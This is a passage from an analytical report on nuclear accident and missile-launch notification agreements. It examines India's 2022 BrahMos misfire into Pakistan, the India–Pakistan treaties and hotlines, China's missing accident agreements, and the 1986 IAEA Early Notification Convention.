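More details emerged because one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. Sharma, the unit's engineering officer, insisted that he had followed procedure completely, NDTV reports. The air force's reply to the court is the fullest official account of the cause. According to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024), the inquiry heard 16 witnesses and found that the missile's "combat connectors" were still plugged into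 a junction box on the launch vehicle. In further passages of the reply quoted by Atia Ali Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani research institute, the air force faults the convoy commander for moving off without having every missile's connectors unplugged. It also faults officers for failing to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching Combat Missile".

The last phrase leaves some doubt about what happened. The commander may have gone through a launch drill believing that the missile could not fire, which would make the launch an accident. If the commander instead launched it deliberately without orders, that would be an unauthorised act, and the 2007 agreement mentions only accidents. The emphasis on the connectors fits the first explanation better. Pakistan's question about rogue elements was still reasonable, and a joint investigation would have been the obvious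 way to answer it.

### Did India break an agreement?

Several agreements between the two countries could apply to the launch, and they give different answers.

Article 2 of the 2007 agreement required India to notify Pakistan immediately if the launch was an "accident relating to nuclear weapons" that met the agreement's tests of risk. The case that India breached this duty starts from how the launch looked in Pakistan. According to the CISS blog, published by the institute that Kazmi writes for, an adversary cannot safely assume that a BrahMos in flight carries a conventional warhead. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, reports that an unnamed Pakistani official told Reuters the missile could carry a nuclear warhead. "Relating to" is also looser than "involving", so a lawyer could stretch it to cover a missile that the other side might take for a nuclear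 one.

The article's closing paragraph requires the launch to have had a "security implication" for Pakistan, and the best evidence that it did came from the Indian government's own lawyer. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that the lawyer, opposing Sharma's challenge in March 2023, told the court that the missile "could have led to a situation of war".

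The argument that India did not breach the 2007 agreement is that the missile, a BrahMos, is not a nuclear weapon. The US Air Force's intelligence centre for missiles lists BrahMos as conventional, and the Federation of American Scientists finds no public evidence that it can carry a nuclear warhead. The physicists Zia Mian and M.V. Ramana, writing in Scientific American, conclude that it was apparently not designed to. The Stimson Center calls the agreement "untested", on the grounds that neither country has had an accident involving nuclear weapons.

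This is the better reading of the text. Article 2 also tells the responsible government to minimise the radiological consequences of "such an accident", which makes no sense for a missile with nothing radioactive on board. The lawyer's admission satisfies the test of security implications, but the missile was still not a nuclear weapon. Pakistan does not seem to have claimed otherwise. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022) refers to "accidental or unauthorized launch of missiles in a nuclearized environment" but does not mention the agreement.

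The 1999 Lahore memorandum fits the launch more closely, because it also covers unexplained incidents that could create a risk of nuclear war, whether or not they involve a nuclear weapon. The Diplomat (2022) noted that commentators often cited it after the misfire. The missile was unexplained in Pakistan on the evening of 9 March. It is harder to say whether it could have created a risk of nuclear war, since relations were calm, but the reported preparations for a strike suggest that the risk was not negligible. India could still dispute whether the memorandum is binding.

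The most convincing case for a breach rests on a non-nuclear agreement from April 1991, which sets out what the two countries must do if one side's air force strays into the other's airspace. PA-X's text of the *Agreement Between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations* requires a country to promptly investigate any inadvertent violation and inform the other air force's headquarters of the results "without delay". Clary argues that India's two-day silence appears to contradict this duty.

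In its defence, India could argue that the 1991 agreement does not cover missiles, because most of it concerns aircraft and its preamble refers to the two air forces operating near each other's airspace. India could also argue that Article 1 requires a government to report the results of an investigation, and that it had no results on 11 March. But Article 1 refers to violations of airspace without limiting them to aircraft. Under Article 5, each side should also promptly notify the other of flight safety matters, using the telephone line between the two army headquarters. A missile crossing busy air routes is plainly a flight safety matter, and India reportedly did not use the line.

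### The 2005 agreement on missile tests

Some critics also compare India's silence with what the 2005 agreement on announcing missile tests requires, because it is the India–Pakistan agreement on missile launches. Kimball contrasts India's 48-hour delay with the notice required under the agreement. This is a fair criticism of India's conduct, but the agreement did not apply to this launch.

The 2005 agreement, reprinted in the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012), applies only when a government "intends to undertake" a flight test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. The missile that landed in Pakistan was a BrahMos, a cruise missile, which flies under power like an aircraft, whereas a ballistic missile burns its fuel early in the flight and then coasts along an arc. India also did not intend to launch it. KSG India, an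 Indian exam-coaching company, quotes the Pakistani military briefer as saying of tests, "for these kind of missiles we do not share information". If the quotation is accurate, Pakistan's military accepted from the start that the agreement did not help it.

The agreement requires the launch site and flight path of a ballistic missile test to be at least 40 kilometres from the border and the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and the planned impact area to be at least 70 kilometres away. Each side gives at least three days' notice of a five-day period in which it plans to launch. The standard form contains only the two governments' names, the dates and a confirmation that the test will respect these distances. It does not include the type of missile or the launch site.

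India and Pakistan have not always agreed on which missile tests they must announce. According to the Stimson Center, Pakistan resented India's unannounced test of a submarine-launched missile in 2016. Neither country reliably announces tests of short-range missiles. Alberque and colleagues call compliance spotty and note that a country may launch several missiles in the same period, which could hide an attack among the tests.

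After the accident, many people proposed extending the two countries' missile agreement to cruise missiles, as Pakistan had wanted for years. India and Pakistan had discussed the idea at talks in December 2011 but disagreed (Dawn, 2012). Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* explains that the accident did not change India's mind because signing a new agreement would have meant conceding that Pakistan's criticism was right, at a time when India wanted as little to do with Pakistan as possible.

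It isn't clear that requiring notice of cruise missile tests would have helped with this accident. The Stimson Center's 2024 study argues that notice would have let Pakistan prepare for a test that went off course, but nobody had planned a test. If India announced every cruise missile test, an unannounced missile might look more like an attack.

Other proposals address the accident more directly. Clary suggests that both countries aim their missiles by default at empty areas such as the Thar desert, and that India stop using real Pakistani coordinates in exercises if it has done so. *Accidental/Inadvertent Indian Missile Launch and Procedural Arms Control in South Asia* includes incident notification among five measures it applies to the 2022 launch. A duty to report any missile that crosses the border, whatever its payload, would have settled the argument about the 2007 text.

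### Was the 2007 agreement still in force?

The 2007 agreement, which lapses every five years unless both governments extend it, may have expired before the missile landed.

Experts from the two countries held formal talks in December 2011, after a four-year gap that followed the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, and recommended the first renewal. Both foreign ministries announced it, with effect from 21 February 2012. The second renewal needed no meeting. Dawn reported that Pakistan proposed it a few weeks before the deadline and that India agreed in a diplomatic note. Pakistan announced the extension on 21 February 2017, the day after the previous term had ended.

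The High Commission of India in Islamabad confirmed that the earlier term ran to 20 February 2017 and was extended for five years. The next term therefore ended on 20 February 2022, seventeen days before the accident. Web searches turn up no announcement by either government of a third extension.

India and Pakistan may have quietly renewed the agreement in 2022 by exchanging notes, as they did in 2017, though both had publicised the earlier extensions. The Stimson Center's study of May 2024 treats the agreement as part of the existing arrangements, and Alberque and colleagues list it in 2026. Neither source mentions a renewal in 2022, so both may rest on the assumption that the agreement continued.

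If the two governments did renew the 2007 agreement, its present term ends on 20 February 2027, and they must agree to renew it again by then. If they did not, India had no duty under it on 9 March 2022, regardless of whether the missile could carry a nuclear warhead, and the Lahore memorandum is again their main text on nuclear accidents. A lapse would also help explain why Pakistan did not cite the agreement, although the fact that the missile was conventional is enough to explain this.

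The 2005 agreement avoids this uncertainty. It renews automatically every five years unless one side decides otherwise, so it stays in force when the two governments are not speaking.

### The hotlines in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India launched its first strikes on 7 May. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's Director General of Military Operations, later told reporters that he had tried to contact his Pakistani counterpart afterwards to explain the strikes, and that Pakistan had rebuffed him.

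The army hotline worked on 10 May, when both sides wanted to stop fighting. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced that the Pakistani DGMO had called Ghai at 15:35 Indian time and that they had agreed to cease fire from 17:00. The two officers spoke again on 12 May. American officials and other foreign diplomats had also been passing messages between the two governments, so the call probably settled the details of a decision that political leaders had already made. There is no public report that the foreign secretaries used their own hotline. A year earlier, the Stimson Center had found that they were not known to have used it in any crisis.

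The channels that the 2007 agreement relies on have a mixed record. The equipment worked and the officers knew how to reach each other, but Ghai's account suggests that a DGMO may decline to hear an explanation during a crisis, when a message about an accident would matter most.

The fighting would also make another stray BrahMos more dangerous. According to the CISS blog, several reports indicated that India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani military targets in May 2025. In 2022 Pakistani officers could suppose a lone missile was a mistake, partly because India had never attacked them with a BrahMos, but they would now find a mistake harder to believe.

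India and Pakistan could still send each other at least some safety warnings through ordinary diplomatic channels a few months after the fighting. In August 2025 India alerted Pakistan to a risk of flooding through its high commission in Islamabad. However, a flood gives hours or days of warning, and telling another country about the risk reveals no military secrets.

### The yearly exchange of nuclear lists

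An older agreement has a much clearer record. On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Article I, reprinted in the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time*, forbids any action aimed at damaging them, and Article II requires each country to give the other the latitude and longitude of its facilities every 1 January. Pakistan had worried about such an attack since 1981, when Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor in Iraq. India feared Pakistan's new American F-16 fighters.

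The two governments first exchanged lists in 1992 and have done so every year since, following a fixed routine. In 2022, Pakistani officials gave their list to an Indian diplomat in Islamabad at 10:30 local time, and Indian officials gave theirs to a Pakistani diplomat in New Delhi at 11:00, according to *Annual Exchange of List of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2022) from Pakistan's Press Information Department. Pakistan is half an hour behind India, so the handovers were simultaneous and neither side had to go first. Alberque and colleagues, writing a year after the 2025 fighting, say the exchanges have continued through every period of tension.

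Both governments announce the exchange each January, so anyone can check whether they have met this duty. The lists are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are complete. The Stimson Center cites studies that found the lists omit newly built facilities. Toby Dalton, in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment (2017), calls the agreement "merely symbolic" and notes that it has no provisions for verification. The Stanley Center replies that the agreement has lasted because it requires so little, and that expanding it could put this record at risk.

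Outsiders also learn little from the exchange about the more important promise, not to attack. In May 2025 rumours spread that India had struck Kirana Hills, a Pakistani military site that many people associate with nuclear weapons. India's Air Marshal A.K. Bharti denied it at a press conference, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation. The public had to rely on those statements because nobody outside the two governments knows whether the site was on Pakistan's list.

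Still, exchanging the lists gives officials in both capitals a reason to meet every year, even when they have no other business. The 2007 agreement has no equivalent. India and Pakistan could add one with little effort by testing both hotlines on the day they exchange the lists and announcing the tests.

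## China and the nuclear pairs with no accident agreement

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They form 36 pairs, and only four of these have a known accident agreement. China has no known accident agreement with any of the other eight states, and neither does Israel or North Korea.

### Which missing pairs matter

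Five of the 32 pairs without an accident agreement have defence treaties: the United States, Britain and France with one another, and North Korea with both China and Russia. The lack of an agreement matters little between these allies, who may want to hear about fallout but aren't watching each other for a first strike. It also matters little for most of the other 27 pairs, because the two states have no quarrel likely to lead to war. Indian officers, for example, would be unlikely to mistake a British accident for an attack.

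The most dangerous gaps are between the United States and China, China and India, and the United States and North Korea.

China and India fought a war over their border in 1962, and soldiers died in a border clash in the Galwan Valley in 2020. India's Agni-V missile can now reach major Chinese cities. The two governments have detailed rules for the border. A 1996 agreement that Alberque and colleagues describe requires each to announce exercises of 5,000 or more troops nearby and any military aircraft that comes within 10 kilometres of the line between the two armies. None of these rules covers nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed in 2006 to set up a hotline between their prime ministers, but it still doesn't work. Since 2012, India has also wanted a hotline between directors general of military operations, like the one it has with Pakistan. China refused, partly on the grounds that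 the two militaries are organised too differently.

Alberque and colleagues attribute the absence of an accident agreement to a probable lack of high-level interest in long-term stability. Another likely obstacle is that China has never accepted India as a nuclear-weapon state. An agreement about accidents with "each side's nuclear weapons" would come close to accepting India as one, as the 1976 letters did for France.

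The United States has the same difficulty with North Korea, whose nuclear weapons it has spent decades trying to remove. Yet the danger of a misreading there is severe, because a North Korean law of September 2022 requires an immediate and automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. Officers who lost contact with their leaders because of an accident might conclude that such an attack had begun. False alarms can also start on the American side. In January 2018 a state employee in Hawaii mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming missile, and the authorities took 38 minutes to correct it. A North Korean officer who saw the warning could reasonably have wondered whether the Americans were about to retaliate for an attack that North Korea had not made.

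Negotiators could avoid the question of recognition by leaving out the word "nuclear" and requiring each side to report any missile that goes astray, whatever it carries. This might also suit Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons and so could hardly promise to report accidents with them.

| Pair | Urgent channel | Notice of missile launches |
|---|---|---|
| United States–China | Leaders' hotline (1998); defence telephone link (2008) | No agreement; China gave notice of one test in 2024 |
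| China–India | Leaders' hotline agreed in 2006 but not working | No agreement |
| United States–North Korea | Military telephone at Panmunjom, on the Korean border | No agreement |
| China–Russia | Leaders' hotline (1998); defence ministries' hotline (2008) | Agreement signed in 2009 |

### What China has accepted

China has agreed to be more open with Russia about its forces than its reputation suggests. In 1996 and 1997 it signed two agreements with Russia and three Central Asian states on forces near their shared borders. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the first requires a yearly exchange of data on those forces and the second allows four inspections a year.

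On 13 October 2009 China and Russia agreed to tell each other about missile launches. Russia had pressed for this because, as Alberque and colleagues explain, China fires most of its intercontinental test missiles roughly towards Russian territory. The agreement covers ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres fired in the other country's general direction, and space rockets fired in any direction. The launching country must give notice between 30 days and 24 hours before the launch, stating the launch area, date and time, and, for a missile, the expected impact area. It must send a second notice within 48 hours after the launch.

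The agreement also lets each side leave one missile launch unannounced in the first five years, and two a year after that. The 1988 US–Soviet agreement has no such allowance. All the notices are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether either side has stayed within its limit.

The two countries' defence ministers extended the agreement by ten years on 15 December 2020, the day before it was due to expire, according to China's State Council (2020). The lower house of Russia's parliament ratified the extension the following October, TASS reported. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Wang Wenbin, then presented it as proof of the high level of the two countries' partnership, according to CGTN (2021).

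The 2009 agreement requires notice of launches but not of accidents, the reverse of the French and British agreements. If China fired a missile towards Russia by mistake, it could not have given advance notice, and the agreement would then give it 48 hours to send the second notice, although Russia would need an explanation within minutes.

China's links with the United States have worked less well. The defence telephone link of 2008 requires 48 hours' notice of a call except in an emergency, and China first placed a call on it in 2019. China broke off all defence contacts in August 2022, and Alberque and colleagues record that it then refused nearly all senior military contact until Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

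One of the refusals followed an event that China itself called an accident. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. After the Pentagon made its presence public, China's foreign ministry said it was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. An American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February. With tension at its highest, the Chinese defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary, saying that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere. The balloon had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but China, like India after the BrahMos launch, explained the event only after the other side had announced it.

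### The missile test of September 2024

On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. The Chinese defence ministry called the launch routine and said it had notified "relevant countries" in advance, according to Xinhua's *PLA launches intercontinental ballistic missile into Pacific Ocean* (2024). The launch was unusual, however, because China had last fired such a missile over the Pacific in 1980.

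The Pentagon confirmed that the United States had received "some advanced notification", as BNN Bloomberg's *China launches ICBM with dummy warhead into Pacific Ocean* (2024) reports. Australia, France and New Zealand were also told, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Conducts Rare ICBM Test Over Pacific*, and Alberque and colleagues add Japan. The president of French Polynesia complained that nobody had told his government the missile was heading for its waters, so the notice to France seems not to have reached his government.

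Jiang (2024), *China says it issued advance notice before ICBM launch*, reports that China's defence spokesman presented the notices as evidence of openness. They show that China can warn Washington about a missile test when it wants to. Alberque and colleagues think China gave notice because the launch was so unusual and it feared an outcry from its neighbours. China did not commit to giving notice of its next launch.

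The test also gave China a reason to be wary of giving advance notice. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists said the United States had sent a Cobra Ball, an aircraft that records missile flights, to collect data on the missile and its warhead. China has long worried that advance notice would help American intelligence collect such data. The United States may not have needed the notice, however, because China also issues public warnings to ships and aircraft before such tests.

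### China's reasons and its critics

China's official argument is about who causes the danger. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control, which Alberque and colleagues quote, calls for preventing crises first. It also condemns the hypocrisy of asking for less nuclear risk while "inciting confrontation and creating crises". China used almost the same words in a 2023 paper for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

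American ships and aircraft patrol near China's coast, and China would rather they stopped. Its underlying worry is that rules making encounters safer would also make the patrols less risky for the United States, which might then send more of them. This is a reasonable objection to rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea, but a much weaker one to an accident agreement, because a promise to report lost warheads would not lead any American commander to sail closer to China.

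China also relies on secrecy to protect a nuclear force much smaller than the American or Russian one. Many of its missiles travel on lorries, and regular notice of tests could reveal how the crews operate. Again, this is a better argument against launch notices than against accident notices, because a government announces every test under a launch agreement but would report an accident rarely, and only when a rival might already have noticed something. An accident notice could still reveal where a weapon had been, which Chinese officers might find hard to accept.

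China also complains that stronger powers write the rules. It has stayed out of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement in which 145 states promise to announce missile and space launches. Chinese officials say that established missile powers drew it up without enough regard for developing countries, and that the United Nations should handle the subject. They also want the United States and Russia to cut their much larger arsenals first, and they ask every nuclear power to copy China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

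In 1971 Zhou Enlai declined an accident agreement because China had promised not to use nuclear weapons first and because its weapons were still experimental. Only the first reason still applies. But a no-first-use promise cannot replace an accident agreement, because it restrains a government's decisions and an accident happens without one. The promise helps only if the other side believes it, since that side might then be more likely to see an unexplained Chinese missile as a mistake.

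American officials take a harsher view of China's motives. In its 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon says China treats defence contacts as "a tool to punish or reward the United States". Alberque and colleagues, whose study the British government funded, go further, writing that China is still pursuing more risk rather than less, especially towards the West, and believes it can control escalation up to the nuclear level. The suspension of 2022–23 fits the Pentagon's description well. The broader charge is harder to reconcile with China's agreements with Russia, and Alberque and colleagues concede that China opposes launch notices for practical and political reasons, not doctrinal ones.

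China and the United States also seem to disagree about what such an agreement implies about a relationship. China refused to negotiate a US–Soviet style agreement on incidents at sea, saying it would imply that the two countries were enemies, and it presents its notices to Russia as a sign of friendship. Washington has tended to think the opposite, as its answer to France in 1972 showed. China might therefore be more likely to accept an American offer modelled on China's 2009 agreement with Russia, whose preamble mentions increasing trust but not nuclear war.

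Another, more mundane explanation for the unanswered calls is that the Communist Party keeps close control over the armed forces, so a Chinese officer may need political approval before speaking to an American one. Waiting for approval would slow an accident notice in either direction, even if both governments had promised to send one.

China's view may be changing as it builds its own early-warning system. A country without such a system cannot mistake a harmless rocket on its radar for an attack. Once China has radars and satellites to detect American missiles, its officers will face the same false alarms as their American and Russian counterparts, and will have more reason to want an explanation from Washington.

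### The five-power drafts

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, which form ten pairs. Three pairs have accident agreements, and another three are NATO allies. The remaining four all include China, so a five-power accident agreement would mainly bring China in.

The US arms control agency suggested something like this in March 1971, when American officials were looking for subjects to discuss with Beijing. Its list included a hotline, an exchange of information on nuclear weapon safeguards, and a conference of the five powers on accidental war, command and control, and emergency communications. In *The PRC and Arms Control*, Kissinger's aide Holdridge (1971) warned him that China might see the conference as an attempt to impose nuclear restrictions on it. China already regarded the test ban and the non-proliferation treaty as "nuclear blackmail" by the superpowers.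 His warning proved right in August, when China publicly rejected the Soviet proposal for a five-power conference. American officials considered the safeguards exchange more promising, and placed it in the first of three groups of possible steps and the conference in the third.

A 1982 British Foreign Office file on relations between the Soviet Union, the United States and China, FCO 28/4731, includes a draft five-power agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. Only the archive's description of the file, *Eastern European and Soviet Department*, is readily available. It does not show who proposed the draft, whether China saw it, or why it went no further.

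The description lists "legal and treaty material", so the file may hold the text itself. It also mentions the start of regular talks between China and the Soviet Union, and two newspaper cuttings that the archive removed date from October and November 1982. A Soviet proposal would fit that setting, and since 1971 Moscow had wanted a text that others could join. But the department that kept the file dealt with the Soviet Union, so it would have held papers on Soviet relations whoever wrote the draft. The British government could also have written it, having signed its own agreement with Moscow five years earlier. Reading the file would probably show who did.

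### Centres in all five capitals

The current version of the idea starts with a system for exchanging missile launch notices instead of a treaty on accidents. In June 2023 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, proposed that the five powers notify one another of missile launches. That October Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggested that Britain, France and China set up nuclear risk reduction centres like those in Washington and Moscow, so that all five could exchange the notices.

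The five would begin with briefings in which governments that already exchange notices would show the others what the messages look like, how negotiators agreed on the formats and how technicians keep the links running. Russia and China would explain their 2009 arrangements, and the five would compare these with the US–Russian ones to produce a common format for launch notices. They would build a shared technical system only after everyone was used to sending the notices. The system would include an emergency message that would alert the receiving government at once.

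Experience at the existing centres supports part of this plan. Their operators test the line every two hours. On 11 September 2001, when the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, the American centre told Moscow that US forces had gone on higher alert and that this was not directed at Russia. Before its 1995 rocket launch, Norway notified the Russian foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the officers who watched the radar. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a message through the Russian centre would have reached them, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

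A network of centres would also suit China's political system better than a telephone. Officials approve the format and purpose of routine messages in advance, so no senior leader has to decide whether to answer a call. But China would have to let duty officers send and receive these messages without asking permission each time, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that its government is not used to this.

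Alberque and colleagues focus more on pressuring China. They expect Russia to reject three-way talks with the United States and China because Russia insists on including Britain and France. They suggest, among other things, that the United States, Britain and France start exchanging launch notices and then bring in Russia. This would leave China as the outsider, which Washington had tried to avoid in 1971–73.

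Pressure of this kind has a poor record. China has not joined the Hague Code, despite its wide membership. Russia, by contrast, got its agreement by negotiating alone with China over missiles that flew towards Russian territory. Alberque and colleagues themselves find that two-country launch agreements last longer than wider ones, and also recommend that American and Chinese leaders build directly on the 2024 notice.

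Neither plan would require anyone to report an accident. China could use the special message in Gottemoeller and Zhukov's system to tell the other four governments about a burning warhead, but all five would still have to agree on when a government must send it.

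## The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which any state can join

China already has a duty to warn the United States, Russia and India of some nuclear accidents, because it joined the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. This 1986 treaty, which any state can join, covers accidents at reactors and other nuclear facilities but not accidents with weapons. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties: 132 states and four international organisations. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the parties include every nuclear-armed state except North Korea, which signed in 1986 but has never ratified. So 28 of the 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states have promised to warn each other of a dangerous reactor accident, but only four pairs have an agreement on accidents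 with their weapons.

### From Chernobyl to a treaty in six months

After the accident at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, the Soviet authorities did not tell other countries at once, and those countries learned of it from their own radiation detectors. The French minister Alain Madelin later argued that secrecy was the worst policy and did not even work, since detectors would reveal an accident.

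Austria's chancellor, Fred Sinowatz, proposed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents on 15 May 1986, as his foreign minister recalled in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987). The agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, brought government experts together from 21 July to 15 August. In those four weeks they wrote two treaties, one on notification and one on emergency help. China's delegate called this speed unprecedented, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting* (1987).

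A special session of the IAEA's members adopted both treaties on 26 September, and the notification convention took effect on 27 October, six months and a day after the accident. The United Nations' *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) shows that the drafters made this speed possible by requiring only three states to accept the treaty before it took effect. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway accepted it on the first day. Twelve others, including the Soviet Union, China, Britain and North Korea, said they would apply it before ratifying.

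Governments had a strong motive to hurry because many relied on nuclear power and Chernobyl had frightened their voters. The American energy secretary, John Herrington, told the special session that the future of nuclear energy was at stake. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union could hardly oppose such a treaty, and it supported this one.

### What a government must report, and to whom

Under Article 1, the convention applies to an accident that meets three conditions. First, the accident must involve one of six kinds of facility or activity: reactors, fuel plants, waste plants, the transport and storage of fuel or waste, the use of radioisotopes in fields such as medicine and industry, and their use to power spacecraft. Second, it must release radioactive material or be likely to. Third, the release must have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that could affect safety in another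 state.

The first item on the list is "any nuclear reactor wherever located". On its plain wording, this includes a submarine's reactor but not its warheads. If a navy's missile with a nuclear power source exploded during a test on a coastal range, coverage would depend on the type of power source. Article 1 covers a reactor, but probably not a source that runs on the heat of decaying radioisotopes, because a missile test is neither medicine nor industry and the missile is not a spacecraft. Other countries might be unable to tell which type it was without asking the government that had the accident.

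The threshold also lets states leave some accidents unreported, because the convention gives no figure for how much radiation matters for safety. The Soviet Union had wanted common international standards for contamination after an accident, according to the IAEA's *Programme for Establishing an International Regime* (1986), but the convention contains none. If a fuel plant leaked a radioactive cloud that a dozen countries could detect but that was too thin to hurt anyone, the responsible government could argue that it had no duty to notify anyone, leaving its neighbours to work out where the cloud came from.

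When an accident does meet the conditions, the government has to send information in two stages. It must first notify the states that the release may affect, and the IAEA, "forthwith", giving the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. It can do this directly or let the IAEA pass the message on. It must then promptly supply the details listed in Article 5:

- the time, place and nature of the accident
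- the facility or activity involved
- the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the make-up, quantity and height of the release
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
- the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures outside the site
- how the release is likely to behave over time

The government has to send only the data it has at that point, but must add to them as the emergency develops. This is sensible, since requiring a complete report would give officials a reason to wait. None of the four accident agreements has a comparable list of data.

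Under the convention, a government that has reported an accident must also respond promptly to an affected state's request for more information, as far as is reasonably practicable. The accident agreements let a government ask for information but give the other side no clear duty to reply. Every party to the convention must keep a contact point available at all times.

The IAEA must immediately pass the first notice to all parties and all its members, and supply the details to any that ask. One message therefore reaches all of them. Covering the same 132 states with two-party agreements would take 8,646 agreements, one for each pair.

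Routing messages through the IAEA also helps states that refuse to deal with each other. Iraq and Saudi Arabia both joined while declaring that they did not thereby recognise Israel, which is also a party. Saudi Arabia added that it would have no involvement with Israel on the convention's subject. Israel objected to both declarations and said it would treat the two countries the same way. After that exchange, it is doubtful how far they have direct obligations to each other, but a Saudi notice to the IAEA would still reach Israel. The same route could help where recognition prevents a two-party agreement, as it does between China and India.

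Enforcement is weak, as it is in the accident agreements. If a dispute is unresolved after a year, a party can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states may opt out. Of the eight nuclear-armed parties, all but Britain have opted out, so none of them can use the convention to take another to court.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge how well governments have complied. The convention does not require anyone to publish a notice, and a government can supply the details in confidence. When no notice is public, the government may have kept quiet, told its neighbours privately, or decided that the release was too small to require notice.

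### What the nuclear powers promised about weapons

India wanted the convention to cover weapons. Its delegate, Raja Ramanna, told the special session that an accident with a nuclear weapon was no different in substance from one at a civil plant, and that the defence services of certain countries had apparently kept weapons out of the convention. The compromise was Article 3, under which states "may notify" other nuclear accidents. No treaty had stopped governments from reporting such accidents, so the article added almost nothing by itself, but it mattered because all five recognised nuclear powers promised to use it.

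| State | What it promised to report | Form of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | All nuclear accidents, including those with nuclear weapons and nuclear tests | Written proposals to the special session |
| Britain | Accidents to military facilities or equipment that could have the same effects abroad | Speech, then a declaration on signing, repeated on ratifying in 1990 |
| United States | Any other nuclear accident that had or might have radiological effects across a border | Speech |
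| China | Other nuclear accidents that might have radiological effects across a border | Speech, then a note to the IAEA in November 1986 |
| France | "Appropriate information" on other accidents likely to have significant effects across a border | Speech, subject to conditions that a French expert had set out in August |

The Soviet promise was the most explicit about weapons, and Moscow called on all other states to do the same. Britain was the only one of the five to attach its promise to the treaty. In its declaration, printed in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, Britain said it "would in practice notify" the IAEA and the states affected. The American and Chinese promises are broad enough to include weapons but do not mention them. China's representative to the IAEA repeated in writing, in a note of 24 November, that China would notify "on a voluntary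 basis" (China, 1986).

Other governments disagreed about how far these promises bound the five powers. India said it was signing in view of their "solemn assurance" that they would notify all accidents, and that it gave public declarations of policy the same weight as other international commitments. India overstated the assurance, since most of the five had promised to notify only accidents with effects abroad. Egypt and Sri Lanka also said they read the convention in the light of the five powers' promises, but they described these more accurately as a readiness to notify voluntarily. Mauritius simply regretted that the convention left out military accidents.

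A public promise by one government can bind it legally. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its own statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the court looked for an intention to be bound, and a government that calls its notices voluntary shows little sign of one. Britain's declaration has the best claim to be a legal commitment because it is formal and Britain made it twice, though its phrase "in practice" sounds more like a description of policy than a promise.

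The promises would in any case cover only part of what an accident agreement covers. They apply to radiation that crosses a border, and the convention does not address accidents that look like attacks. India's stray BrahMos missile, which carried nothing radioactive, would fall outside it. China has no accident agreement with any country, so the 1986 promise is still the nearest thing it has to a commitment to report a burning warhead.

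India, Pakistan and Israel made no such promises about their own weapons. When India ratified the convention in 1988, it complained at length in its declaration that the nuclear powers were not obliged to report weapon accidents. India openly became a nuclear power itself ten years later, but the declaration it has on file still contains no offer to report accidents with its own weapons.

### Wording that India and Pakistan took over

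The 2007 agreement between India and Pakistan did part of what India had asked for in 1986, but only for those two countries. Both had been parties to the convention since the 1980s. Article 1 of the convention covers an accident that might cause an "international transboundary release that could be of radiological safety significance" for another country. Article 2 of the agreement uses the same phrase, according to the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, so the negotiators were clearly working from the convention.

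The Indian and Pakistani negotiators made one important change to the convention's wording. They replaced "for another State" with "or have security implication for the other Party". The convention's drafters were thinking of people downwind of a reactor and had no need to mention security. India and Pakistan also had to consider that officers might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

India and Pakistan left out most of the convention's provisions, including the list of what information to send and the duty to answer questions. Their agreement also restricts sharing, whereas a notice under the convention goes to every party through the IAEA. The restriction is reasonable for weapons, since neither country would report much if it expected the details to reach more than a hundred governments.

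### The British–Soviet agreement of 1990

Article 9 of the convention invites its parties to make further arrangements among themselves. Finland's delegate said in 1986 that neighbours would often want to go beyond the general rules, because an accident near a border could leave so little time. Britain and the Soviet Union were not neighbours, but they signed such an agreement in Moscow on 10 April 1990, two months after Britain ratified the convention. It took effect the same day.

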